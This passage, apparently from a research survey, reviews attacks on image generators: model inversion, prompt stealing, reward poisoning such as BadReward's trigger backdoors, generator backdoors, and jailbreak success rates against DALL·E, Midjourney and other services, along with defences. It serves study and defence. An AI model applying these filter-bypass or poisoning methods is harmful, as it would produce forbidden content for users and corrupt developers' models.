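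RLB-MI's success also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. It uses soft actor-critic, which rewards the agent for varying its actions. On CelebA, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time with soft actor-critic, 67.7% with the algorithm that Abbasian and colleagues used, and 38.0% with an older one. The older algorithm did worse than MIRROR's evolutionary search, so reinforcement learning isn't always better than simpler methods here.

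*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) kept the same states and actions but trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation. The agent receives a reward when the classifier labels either the state's image or the action's image as the target, and a bonus when the two labels differ. This reward requires only labels, not confidence scores, but it is much sparser because a random face will rarely receive one particular label out of 1,000. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it reaches the target, but it is just as large when neither image matches the target.

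Shou reports success rates of 79.7% on CelebA, 44.3% on PubFig83 and 48.5% on FaceScrub, which are 3 to 5 percentage points above RLB-MI's in the same tests. Several inconsistencies make this lead hard to trust:

- A table lists 20,000 queries, while the text gives 40,000 episodes. Each step of the published algorithm classifies two images, so 40,000 episodes would take at least 80,000 classifications.
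- The text says that 79.7% beats KED-MI's 82.4%, while the table gives KED-MI 72.4%.
- According to the paper, the classifiers learned from the public identities, with the private ones kept for evaluation. Taken literally, they never saw the people whose faces the attack is meant to recover.
- Success on PubFig83 rises from 44.3% to 85.3% when the generator learns from FFHQ, although a mismatch of this kind lowered RLB-MI's success on all three datasets in the 2023 tests.

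Both papers make it plausible that an agent can search a latent space using only a black box's outputs. They provide little evidence about attacks on image services, because in both the attacker owns the generator and can give it any latent code.

### Steering towards a given picture

An attacker who can only send prompts can still try to reproduce a specific image. In *PROMPTMINER*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with an existing image and search for a prompt that reproduces it. They call this prompt stealing, since some people sell carefully written prompts on online marketplaces. The same method could help investigators work out which model made an image. The reward can be just similarity to the target image, because there is no filter to pass.

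PromptMiner trains a policy that writes a prompt one token at a time. The policy's state is the target picture and the prompt so far. PromptMiner builds on an existing image-captioning program and trains only a small added network, which first learns to imitate the captions and then learns from rewards through proximal policy optimisation. When the prompt is complete, the target model generates an image from it. The reward is the image's similarity to the target picture according to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space.

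A reward that arrives only at the end gives no direct feedback on individual words. PromptMiner therefore scores each partial prompt $s_t$ by its similarity to the target picture, $\Phi(s_t)$, which it can compute without querying the generator. After each token, the learner receives

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. At the end, it receives the image similarity minus the last $\Phi$. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1, the target shows a grey cat, and the scores rise from 0.10 to 0.18 and then to 0.25 as the prompt grows. If the final image scores 0.90, the learner receives 0.08, 0.07 and 0.65. These add up to 0.80, which is the final score minus the starting score.

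The intermediate scores always cancel in this way, so they can speed up learning without changing which prompt is best. Partial credit for passing a filter, as in Reason2Attack, can change which prompt is best because the learner keeps the credit even if the final image is wrong. In the team's tests, the added rewards made learning faster.

The learned prompt mostly captures the picture's subject. A second stage, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, adds details of style. A vision-language model proposes changes, the generator draws each version, and the program keeps those that score best.

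Li, Zhang and colleagues tested PromptMiner on four open image models, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Its highest CLIP similarity was 0.958, with FLUX.1 dev on everyday scenes, compared with 0.923 for prompts written by GPT-4o. The team also tested it on 50 images from unknown generators, which meant searching on a surrogate model. PromptMiner scored 0.863 on these images, and the best rival scored 0.803.

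CLIP similarity was both the reward and the main measure of success, so the results probably overstate PromptMiner's performance. PromptMiner also did better on LPIPS, a separate measure of visual difference where lower is better, scoring 0.345 on the everyday scenes against 0.407 for GPT-4o. On the images from unknown generators, the difference nearly vanished, at 0.622 against 0.627. In a small study of 30 cases, people rated PromptMiner's images as closest to the targets.

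The method is better at reproducing pictures than at recovering the original words. On images from unknown generators, its prompts were about as close to the originals as GPT-4o's, with text similarity scores of 0.545 and 0.544 respectively. This limitation would matter to an investigator trying to establish exactly what a user typed, though perhaps not to someone who wants to sell a copied prompt.

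About 100 queries for each stage gave good results. Using more queries for reinforcement learning improved the final score for prompts with many style terms but made little difference for simple scenes. The learning stage was always given at least 50 queries, so this comparison doesn't show how well the second stage would do alone. Some competing methods also had fewer attempts. The captioning program BLIP, for example, describes a picture without generating any images. A fairer baseline would ask GPT-4o for 200 prompts, generate an image from each, and keep the best.

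A seller might try to protect a prompt by altering the published picture. In this test, PromptMiner's similarity score was 0.911 with no defence, 0.903 with random noise, 0.902 with small blocks of the picture shifted, and 0.887 with a visible watermark. All three defences leave the subject recognisable, which is enough for the attack to work.

### A policy that acts while the image forms

*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for improving ordinary image generation, provides good evidence that a learned policy can control intermediate steps. It leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and trains a small network to choose the generator's settings at each step. Black and colleagues instead used the diffusion model itself as the policy, and each action was a whole new noisy image.

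AdaGen's state is the step number and the partly formed image. For a diffusion model, the action consists of two numbers. One determines how much noise the next step removes. The other, the guidance scale $w$, determines how strongly the requested content affects the image:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{request}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{no request}}$$

Here, $\epsilon$ is the noise the model predicts with or without the request. If one entry of the prediction is 0.5 with a request for a cat and 0.3 without it, a guidance scale of 2 gives 0.9, which exaggerates the request's effect.

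The policy receives a reward only when the image is complete. On DiT-XL, a diffusion model that generates images of objects from named categories, the policy improved the FID score from 3.31 to 2.19 with 16 steps and from 9.71 to 5.31 with 4 steps. The standard settings needed 50 steps to reach 2.29. The FID score improved less on Stable Diffusion, from 9.03 to 8.14 with 32 steps.

The policy may depend less on the details of each half-finished image than its design suggests. In one 32-step test on another type of generator, the learned settings varied erratically. When the team replaced them with a straight line between the first and last values, the images improved slightly. The team then smoothed the policy's choices during training, which made learning more stable.

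Ni and colleagues also found that simple rewards were easy to exploit. Optimising FID gave good scores but poor images, and a reward model trained on human preferences led to images in similar styles. They instead trained a second network alongside the policy to tell real images from generated ones, so that the reward kept changing as the policy improved.

Replacing AdaGen's reward with a detector for forbidden content would turn it into an attack, but probably a limited one, because the two settings can strengthen what the prompt asks for, but an attacker often needs content the prompt leaves out. A policy that chooses the starting noise is less constrained. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) trained such a policy with reinforcement learning to make images match their prompts better, and found the largest gains when the generator took few steps.

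### Attacks on a victim's intermediate steps

Han and Lee tested an attack that begins with a harmless prompt and switches to a forbidden one partway through generation. In a harmless example, the model might start drawing an empty red chair and then be asked for a cat on it. At the switch, the attacker also adds a small change to the latent code, chosen by gradient to raise the forbidden-content score of the finished image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 without an added safeguard, 44% of images were unsafe with no attack. The share rose to 60% with an early switch, 72% with a middle switch and 65% with a late one.

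These figures combine the effects of the new prompt and the altered latent code, so they don't show how much each contributed. The attacker needs the model's gradients and the ability to replace the prompt and overwrite the latent code while the model runs. Anyone with that much control can usually delete an ordinary filter, so the attack matters mainly for safeguards built into the generation process.

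Concept erasure is one such safeguard, and several studies have brought erased concepts back by changing the starting latent code. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) takes a picture of an erased concept, such as a church, and runs the generation process roughly in reverse to find a starting code. From that code, a model whose concept of a church was supposedly erased generates one again. *TINA+* (2026) performs a similar test without a text prompt. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) finds that models which suppress an erased concept under simple text prompts can still generate it when given another kind of input.

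These tests are better suited to auditing a model than to attacking it, because the person running them already has a picture of the erased concept. They are still evidence against a claim that erasure has removed the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a stronger attack, which starts from such a code and improves it while running the original and erased models side by side, so the attacker needs both models.

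Recovering erased concepts may not require learning. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) adds more noise than usual during generation. The standard deterministic process produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time, and the extra noise made them more recognisable across 13 concepts and three erasure methods. This requires control of the sampling process but no training, so it is a baseline that any learned attack on these steps should beat.

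None of these attacks uses reinforcement learning. There seems to be no published attack that uses a learned policy to change the denoising steps of a victim's model, and no published test of one on a hosted service. This is probably because someone with a copy of the model can usually use gradients, while someone without a copy can't reach the steps. Reinforcement learning would mainly help an attacker who controls the generator but must get the score from a black box, such as a company's image filter, or who lacks the computing resources to calculate gradients through every step.

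Most of these attacks could work on a hosted service only if it let customers write to its latent codes. If the service only lets them choose a seed or a guidance scale, an attacker could treat the choice as a bandit problem, but would still have to send a prompt and get the finished picture past the service's filters.

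## Experiments that corrupt the reward during fine-tuning

Unlike the attacks described so far, which act on a finished generator, reward poisoning corrupts the feedback that a developer uses for fine-tuning. The developer's own training then steers the model, so the attacker doesn't need to query the finished generator or run any reinforcement learning.

### From preferences to a tuned generator

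Each preference example consists of a prompt $p$, an image $x_w$ that an annotator preferred and an image $x_l$ that they rejected. Developers can fit a reward model to these examples and then train the generator on the reward model's scores, for example with Flow-GRPO. This training is online because the generator keeps producing new images for the reward model to score.

Another method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, needs neither a reward model nor new images. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the generator in training gives to images, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the original generator. DPO reduces the loss

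$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid p)}\right)$$

which falls as the preferred image gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because a diffusion model's exact image probabilities are impractical to compute, Diffusion-DPO, which *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) calls the state of the art, works with its noise predictions instead.

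The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the preferred and rejected images, so it can fall even when the preferred image becomes less likely. For example, it falls if both images start at a probability of 0.10 and training lowers the preferred one to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.04. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Diffusion-DPO can worsen the model's fit to both images.

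Neither method can distinguish correct comparisons from false ones. *Diffusion-NPO* (2025) makes harmless use of this by reversing the preference pairs to train a second model towards images that people dislike, so that the main generator can steer away from them.

### BadReward

In *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses a trigger, which is an ordinary word or phrase such as "old", and a concept, such as glasses, that should appear in the image whenever a prompt contains the trigger. Prompts without the trigger should work as before. Because the trigger is ordinary language, people who know nothing about the attack will set it off.

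In the label-controlled setting, the attacker can influence the annotations. They submit one image that openly shows the concept and one that doesn't, and make sure the first is labeled as preferred.

In the clean-label setting, the attacker supplies pairs of images, but the annotators vote honestly. One image in each pair looks like an ordinary, good picture, but small changes to its pixels cause an image encoder to represent it much like a picture of the attacker's target concept. The other image is visibly worse. Annotators might choose a good photograph of a cat over a poor one, for example. If the encoder represents the good photograph like an anime drawing, the reward model learns to give anime cats high scores.

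The 2025 version of the paper assumes that the attacker knows neither the reward model nor the generator. In a revised version from autumn 2026, the clean-label attack requires full access to the reward model's image encoder or, with DPO, to the generator's image encoder. Reward models often use public encoders such as CLIP, which makes this requirement easier to meet.

The 2025 experiments poisoned 3% of the data for two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo. On SD Turbo, the share of "old" prompts that produced glasses rose from 11% to between 92% and 100%, depending on which model made the poisoned images. Those figures match the paper's results for openly visible concepts. With the hidden version, the share was 73% to 83%. The effect also weakened on newly written prompts. When the trigger was a traffic accident and the concept was blood, SD Turbo showed blood in 6% to 75%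 of images for new prompts, compared with 2% before poisoning.

The revised experiments used clean-label pairs, poisoned 2% of the data, and attacked two newer generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table shows how often triggered prompts produced the concept, according to a majority vote of three judges.

| Trigger and concept | SDXL, clean | DPO | Flow-GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | DPO | Flow-GRPO |
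|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | 3.1% | 51.6% | 60.9% | 4.7% | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| Attractive, black skin | 2.3% | 87.5% | 52.4% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| CEO, bald | 4.8% | 53.9% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9.4% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 6.3% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 26.6% | 96.9% | 84.4% | 7.8% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| Cat, anime style | 3.9% | 82.8% | 53.1% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

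The attack worked in every case except the anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

On 1,920 ordinary prompts, two automated scores changed by at most 0.6%. One estimates how well images match their prompts, and the other estimates how much people would like them. A developer who checked only general quality would probably miss the attack. But these scores don't measure how often the concept appears, so they can't rule out a small increase in glasses on prompts without the trigger. On triggered prompts, the same scores fell by 3.0% to 6.3%.

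Duan and colleagues also compared BadReward with Nightshade and B², two attacks that corrupt the images and captions used in supervised fine-tuning. They report that BadReward beat the stronger of the two in 7 of 12 settings and tied in one. This count uses whichever of DPO and Flow-GRPO worked better in each setting, but the developer, not the attacker, chooses the algorithm. BadReward won in 5 of the 12 settings with DPO and in 3 with Flow-GRPO. It therefore isn't clearly more powerful than the older attacks, and its main advantage is that the poisoned images don't look suspicious.

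### Why 2% can be enough

Reward models can tolerate many random labeling errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models for text on preference data with randomly swapped labels. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the reward signal for the smaller model, while the larger model required about 33%.

Random errors are spread over the whole dataset, while an attacker can concentrate on one trigger. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 honest comparisons, 50 of which involve old people. If an attacker adds 200 poisoned comparisons about old people, these make up only about 2% of the data but outnumber the honest comparisons on that subject by four to one.

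The clean data may also contain little information about the concept. For most of the pairs in the table, clean reward models neither favoured nor penalised the concept. They did penalise blood in accident scenes, but the poisoned reward models favoured it more than 80% of the time.

### What the generator must already be able to draw

Duan and colleagues think the anime-cat attack failed because the generator almost never produced an anime cat. Clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced none in 256 images, so online training had no anime cats to reward. SDXL produced them 3.9% of the time before the attack, and Flow-GRPO raised this to 53.1%.

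A short calculation shows why the starting rate matters. Suppose the generator draws the concept with probability $q$, and the poisoned reward model scores it higher than everything else by $\Delta$. If training maximises the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, with strength $\beta$, the best possible result is to draw the concept with probability

$$q^* = \frac{q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{q\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

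If $\Delta/\beta$ is 5, the reward multiplies the odds of the concept by about 148. This raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.60 but leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

The starting rate also affects how quickly the model learns, because a group of images without the concept can't reinforce it. With the groups of four that Duan and colleagues used, about 4% of groups include an image with the concept if $q$ is 0.01, 34% if $q$ is 0.10, and none if $q$ is zero. In practice, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to images slightly closer to the concept, which could lead the generator there gradually, but this didn't happen with the anime cats.

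Finding no examples doesn't prove that the probability is zero, because a generator that draws the concept 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing none in 256 images. A behavior that doesn't appear in tests can also become common with more training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted in language models a tendency to send questions to an outside server that returned correct answers. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on clean data. In one model, the behavior didn't appear during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 the model was using the server nearly every time. When they planted the tendency more weakly, 600 steps of the same training didn't make the behavior appear.

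DPO learns from supplied pairs of images, so the generator doesn't need to produce the concept first. If the preferred image in a pair is an anime cat, the loss favours that image even if the generator has never drawn one. The random noise in a diffusion model gives every image a nonzero probability, so the ratio in the loss is always defined.

DPO did better than Flow-GRPO on the anime cats but reached only 15.6%. Duan and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion 3.5 has little ability to draw in that style. But B² trained the same generator directly on examples, and the generator then drew anime cats in 63.3% of images, so it could learn the style. The hidden pairs may have taught the style less effectively than direct examples. Only one concept failed, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

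### Backdoors in the generator itself

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, and attackers can plant one without altering the reward. In most studies of backdoors in image generators, the attacker tampers with a model and then offers it for download, which gives the attacker far more control than supplying 2% of another developer's data would.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, retrained GANs so that one secret latent code produced a chosen picture while other codes worked as before. For small generators of handwritten digits and everyday objects, they chose an icon of a devil's face because these models wouldn't normally generate it. They also hid a stop sign in StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces. This took less than a day on one chip, while training StyleGAN takes more than 41 days. Ordinary faces changed by just over 2% per pixel on average.

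In most tests on the small generators, a search through a million outputs found nothing resembling the secret picture. Searching for a latent code that reproduces a suspected picture often worked better, but the defender has to guess the picture first. Inspecting the parameters exposed one type of attack on the small models but not on StyleGAN. Rawat and colleagues conclude that no single check is enough and recommend combining several.

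*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) planted backdoors in diffusion models by fine-tuning them on partly poisoned data. The trigger is a faint pattern in the starting noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned, whereas earlier methods typically needed 10%. Truong and Le describe the target as outside the range of images the clean model produces until training expands that range. Online reward training can't expand the range to include the target if the generator never samples anything close to it.

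*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented SemBD, which directly edits the part of the model that connects text to image regions. The trigger is a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, described in any wording. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor worked for all 100 new phrasings in the main test. On SDXL, it also wrongly responded to 37.8% of prompts that left out the subject of the scene.

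Four detectors flagged SemBD's triggered prompts between 2.0% and 25.8% of the time. The same detectors flagged between 5.4% and 18.7% of prompts on a clean model, so three of the four barely distinguished triggered prompts from those on a clean model, or did worse. Further fine-tuning on clean data left the attack's success rate above 90%. Removing half of the model's weights eliminated the backdoor but badly damaged ordinary images.

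| | What the attacker supplies | Trigger | Can it add content that the model never drew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadReward | Some of the preference data | An ordinary word | Not with online training; perhaps weakly with DPO |
| GAN backdoors | A tampered model | A latent code | Yes |
| TooBad | A tampered model | A pattern in the noise | Yes |
| SemBD | A tampered model | A described scene | Not shown: it redirects the trigger to another prompt |

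The GAN and TooBad triggers require some control over the generator's random input, which customers of a hosted service usually don't have. Prompts activate BadReward and SemBD, so these attacks can affect ordinary users of a service built on the affected model.

### Defences of the feedback pipeline

The first version of BadReward proposed three defences but didn't test them. Developers could look for images whose encodings don't fit their prompts, watch for unusual rewards during training, or check the reward model against a second model.

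The revised version tested six ways of finding poisoned comparisons. The most effective one measured how unusual the encoding of the preferred image was. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean comparisons, it caught 23.8% of the poisoned ones. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with 2% poison, it would catch about 48 of the 200 poisoned comparisons and discard 490 clean ones. These figures may overstate its value, because the detector may have been responding to the generator that made the poisoned images rather than to the poison itself.

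Human review did no better at detecting the attack. In a blind test, three people examined each of 120 clean-label pairs. Their majority vote chose the attacker's preferred image in 91.7% of pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious, so collecting votes from more annotators would mostly confirm the poisoned labels. In the label-controlled setting, people chose the attacker's image in only 70.8% of pairs, so repeated voting should help more there. The study was small, but it tests the clean-label attack's assumption that people will choose the attacker's image.

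Filtering the finished images helped only when the filter was designed to block the concept. Across poisoned versions of both generators, 62.1% of accident images contained blood. With a filter called Q16, only 3.9% of all accident images contained blood and got through, but the filter also blocked 43 of the 97 images without blood. With Stable Diffusion's own filter, the share was 59.0%. The other five concepts included things safety filters aren't designed to block, such as glasses and strawberries, and neither filter lowered the share for any of the five by more than 2.7 percentage points.

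There is stronger theory for defending against false labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, studied a simple class of models trained with DPO. Let $z$ be the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss and $v$ the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers. An honest comparison contributes $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))v$ to the gradient, and the same comparison with its label reversed contributes $\beta\sigma(z)v$. Reversing a label therefore changes its contribution by exactly $\beta v$, whatever the model's current parameters.

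A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each label could do if someone had reversed it. One version of the defence removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible effect, and another gives them less weight. If an attacker reverses at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the first version limits the surviving effect on the gradient to

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest possible effect of any remaining comparison. With 10,000 comparisons and 200 reversed labels, this is about 2% of $\delta$. The cost is that the defence also discards honest data, which adds an error of its own.

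The team tested the defence on three sets of text preferences, not on image models. The defence's guarantee also covers only reversed labels, so it doesn't apply to a clean-label attack, which reverses none. The same team's earlier paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), derived conditions under which a given number of reversed labels can't achieve the attacker's aim, but these too cover only reversed labels.

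Another option is to compare the generator's images before and after fine-tuning. Anyone who tested prompts about old people would notice a jump in glasses from 8% to 92%, but it is hard to know which words and concepts to check. Lai and colleagues also recommend monitoring a model's behaviour during and after training.

### How realistic access to the data is

The clean-label attack requires the attacker's images to be among those that annotators compare. If a developer generates all of these images itself, an outsider can only cast false votes. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume access to a crowdsourced annotation process.

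Poisoning a public dataset is easier. In the 2025 version, the attacker posts poisoned comparisons online and a developer downloads them. The experiments used a public dataset of about 13,000 comparisons, so 2% would be about 260. In a dataset of a million, it would be 20,000, which is harder to insert unnoticed. An attacker might need fewer if the trigger is rare in the honest data, but the reported tests don't show how the number needed grows with the size of the dataset.

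Some developers, including the Lens team, use another model's scores at this stage instead of human comparisons. Scoring answers with rules prevents preference poisoning because there are no preference labels to corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO resists preference poisoning for this reason. This holds for the language-model training it describes, but GRPO can also be used with a reward model that has learned from preferences, and Duan and colleagues poisoned Flow-GRPO through such a model. Even with rule-based scoring, attackers can poison the rest of the training data, which is how *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted backdoors in language models.

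## Tests on commercial services, re-tests and recorded misuse

Tests on commercial services resemble real attacks more closely than tests on open models do, but nobody can repeat them exactly because companies can change their filters at any time. Published success rates for learned attacks on these services range from under 1% to 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how teams chose their requests and counted successes.

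### Results for four learned attacks

| Attack | Service | Success rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | DALL·E 2 | 57.15% | The prompt passes and the picture keeps the forbidden content |
| Reason2Attack | DALL·E 3 | 68% | A picture passes and a vision-language model judges it forbidden |
| Reason2Attack | Midjourney | 64% | Same |
| GenBreak (nudity) | leonardo.ai | 70% | The one picture passes and scores above 0.5 for harm |
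| GenBreak (nudity) | stability.ai | 47% | Same |
| GenBreak (nudity) | fal.ai | 30% | Same |
| JANUS | DALL·E 3 | 3.39% | At least one of eight pictures passes and a detector flags it |
| JANUS | Midjourney | 2.59% | Same |

SneakyPrompt and JANUS learn from the target's own responses. Reason2Attack and GenBreak trained language models using open image models, then tested the resulting prompts on commercial services as transfer attacks. These attacks did better than JANUS even though they had no feedback from the service. This may be partly because a language model can write far more varied prompts than JANUS's one-number policy can select, but the tests also differed in almost every other respect.

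The DALL·E 2 result comes from SneakyPrompt's May 2023 preprint. The attack needed 24.49 queries on average, and its success rate was well below the 96.37% it averaged against six filters on Stable Diffusion. Every prompt that had worked once on DALL·E 2 worked again. On Stable Diffusion, prompts that had beaten a text filter also worked every time, but only 59% to 72% of prompts that had beaten a filter involving the image worked again. This suggests that DALL·E 2 relied mainly on checking the prompt. The DALL·E 2 pictures also differed more from those produced by the plain requests than the Stable Diffusion pictures did, with an FID score of 164 compared with 104 to 156 for the five filters on forbidden content. However, the reference pictures came from Stable Diffusion, so some of that difference comes from the two generators' styles.

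Reason2Attack also tested the unmodified requests on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, so its results show how much the attack added. On DALL·E 3, unmodified requests succeeded 9% of the time and the attack 68%. On Midjourney, unmodified requests succeeded 50% of the time, and the attack added only 14 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from sexual content, where the rate rose from 27% to 55%. For violence, it rose from 72% to 73%, a difference of one request out of 100.

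GenBreak tested 100 prompts for each category on each service, with one attempt per prompt. The nudity prompts mostly failed for different reasons on stability.ai and fal.ai. On stability.ai, 95% of the prompts returned a picture, but only 47% of the prompts produced one above the harm threshold, so most failures were pictures that were too mild. Fal.ai blocked 58% of the prompts, and most of those that passed produced a forbidden picture.

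For violence and hate, fal.ai returned an image for every GenBreak prompt. GenBreak's success rates of 80% for violence and 75% for hate therefore reflect what the generator will produce more than the prompts' ability to get past a filter. The older curiosity-driven method, which had no reward for passing filters, reached 74% for violence and 90% for hate.

The results for leonardo.ai and fal.ai, two of the three services, are also less significant because both were running versions of FLUX.1, whose parameters anyone can download. They show that the hosts' filters had gaps, but bypassing those filters gives an attacker less than bypassing the filters on a model that only its owner can run.

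### Three tests of DALL·E 3

A third team attacked DALL·E 3 with CRACK, the system of several language-model agents described earlier. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* reports that the attack succeeded 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The three published success rates are roughly 3%, 44% and 68%.

Differences between the attacks can't explain all of this, because two of the teams also ran the same three older attacks on DALL·E 3 and got very different results. The ranges in the last column cover CRACK's three sets of requests.

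| Older attack | Zheng and colleagues | *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 0.72% | 21–26% |
| PGJ | 2.13% | 20–26% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.57% | 11–25% |

Every attack did at least nine times better in the second test. Reason2Attack's plain requests, at 9%, also did better than JANUS's optimised prompts. The results must depend heavily on the requests, the judges and the way of counting.

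The choice of requests probably explains some of the gap. Zheng and colleagues used 200 sexual or otherwise forbidden prompts that people had written on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Half of the requests in Reason2Attack's test were for violence, and DALL·E 3 let through 16% of plain requests for violence but only 1% of those for sexual content. One of CRACK's three sets covers a broad mix of inappropriate subjects, some of which a service may not block.

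The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more. Reason2Attack used a vision-language model that answered three questions about each picture, on public safety, on ethics and on whether it showed the forbidden category. A picture counted as a success if any two answers were "yes", even if it didn't show the category. The team compared this judge with an ordinary classifier on pictures from three unfiltered open models. Both flagged most of the sexual pictures. For violence, the vision-language model flagged 93% to 100% and the classifier 4% to 12%, so the same pictures could be counted as near-total success or near-total failure, depending on the judge.

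Zheng and colleagues used a single detector for forbidden images. The CRACK test used two others, one of which detects only nudity. None of the three teams scored its images with another team's scoring method, which would have been an easy way to find out how much of the gap comes from differences in scoring.

The teams also divided by different things. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each request and counted each prompt separately. In Reason2Attack's tests on Stable Diffusion, a request counted as a success if any of up to six prompts worked. Suppose each of JANUS's ten prompts for a request had an independent 3.39% chance. The share of requests with at least one success would be

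$$1-(1-0.0339)^{10} \approx 29\%$$

The true share is probably lower because some requests are harder than others, but the example shows how much the unit of counting can change a result.

JANUS had eight pictures per prompt on DALL·E 3, which should have raised its rate above that of a test with four or one. Changes at OpenAI may also have affected the results. The papers appeared between 2025 and September 2026, and an attack that worked in one month may have failed in another. Later tests can't settle this, because the filters used at the time are no longer available.

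### JANUS's figures on DALL·E 3

The DALL·E 3 results disagree even within one paper. With JANUS, 12.98% of prompts pass the text filter, and 12.62% of those succeed at the image stage, so the overall success rate should be about 1.6%. The paper reports 3.39% in its main results and 1.39% for the full version of JANUS in the ablation. With ten prompts for each of 200 requests, these three rates correspond to about 33, 68 and 28 successful prompts.

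The figures for the older attacks in the main results have the same problem. For example, PGJ's two shares multiply to 0.5%, but its overall rate is 2.13%. DALL·E 3 may sometimes have accepted a prompt it had just refused. A prompt would then have had eight chances to pass the text filter as well as eight at the image stage, so the overall rate would exceed the product. This doesn't explain the ablation result, where the shares multiply to 1.7% and the overall rate is lower.

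The discrepancy affects the ranking, because JANUS places above PGJ (2.13%) if its success rate is 3.39%, but below it if the rate is 1.39% or 1.6%. A safer summary is that every attack in this test succeeded with a few percent of prompts at most.

JANUS's success rate on DALL·E 3 also rose faster than expected as more pictures were generated per prompt. Among the prompts that passed the text filter, none succeeded with a single picture, 4.51% (about 12 prompts) succeeded within four and 12.62% (about 33) within eight. If each picture is equally likely to succeed, doubling the number of pictures can at most double the success rate, so the rate within eight should have been no more than about 9%. With so few prompts, the difference may be due to chance, but it is another reason to treat the DALL·E 3 rates as rough.

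The Midjourney figures are more consistent. JANUS's two shares multiply to 2.5%, close to the overall rate of 2.59% in the results. The accompanying text mistakenly gives the image-stage rate, 6.20%, as the overall rate.

### What repeated tries add

JANUS's failures on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo cluster by prompt. If each picture were an independent try, 65% of prompts would have succeeded within eight pictures, but only 43.15% did. The text filter can't be the main reason, because it let through 94% of the prompts. The clustering is even clearer at the image stage alone, where a 17.30% chance per picture would give 78% over eight independent tries, but the actual figure was 46.65%.

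In a simple model that comes close to these results, 48% of the prompts each have a 36% chance of working per picture, and the other 52% never work.

| Pictures per prompt | Independent tries | Simple model | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17.30% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% | 37.01% |
| 8 | 78% | 47% | 46.65% |

In this model, unlimited tries would raise the success rate only from 47% to 48%. After eight failures, writing a new prompt is almost always better for an attacker than requesting another picture. Real prompts surely vary more smoothly, but the model explains why extra pictures stop helping so soon.

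Clustering also makes it impossible to convert a one-picture rate into an eight-picture rate. GenBreak's 30% on fal.ai would become 94% over eight tries if the tries were independent, but would stay at 30% if the same prompts failed every time.

When re-tested, SneakyPrompt's successful prompts worked again on DALL·E 2 100% of the time, but CRACK's worked again on DALL·E 3 only 22% to 25% of the time. The low rate may not matter to an attacker who wants one picture, but someone who hopes to sell or share a list of these prompts would find that most of them fail on any given try.

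### Re-tests on newer services

By 2026, researchers were using SneakyPrompt as a baseline in tests of much newer services. Two of these tests concern a different kind of harm, in which an innocent-looking picture contains harmful writing, such as instructions for a crime. Such pictures are now possible because recent generators can draw long, legible text.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026) covers seven image models, and *TYPO* (July 2026) covers four. The table shows some of their results on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing language models. The last column gives the rate for each paper's new attack.

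| Test | Service | Plain requests | SneakyPrompt | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reading Between the Pixels* | GPT Image 1.5 | 24% | 30% | 44% |
| *Reading Between the Pixels* | Nano Banana Pro | 26% | 30% | 70% |
| *TYPO* | Nano Banana Pro | 12% | 27% | 96% |
| *TYPO* | GPT-Image-2 | 0% | 13% | 95% |
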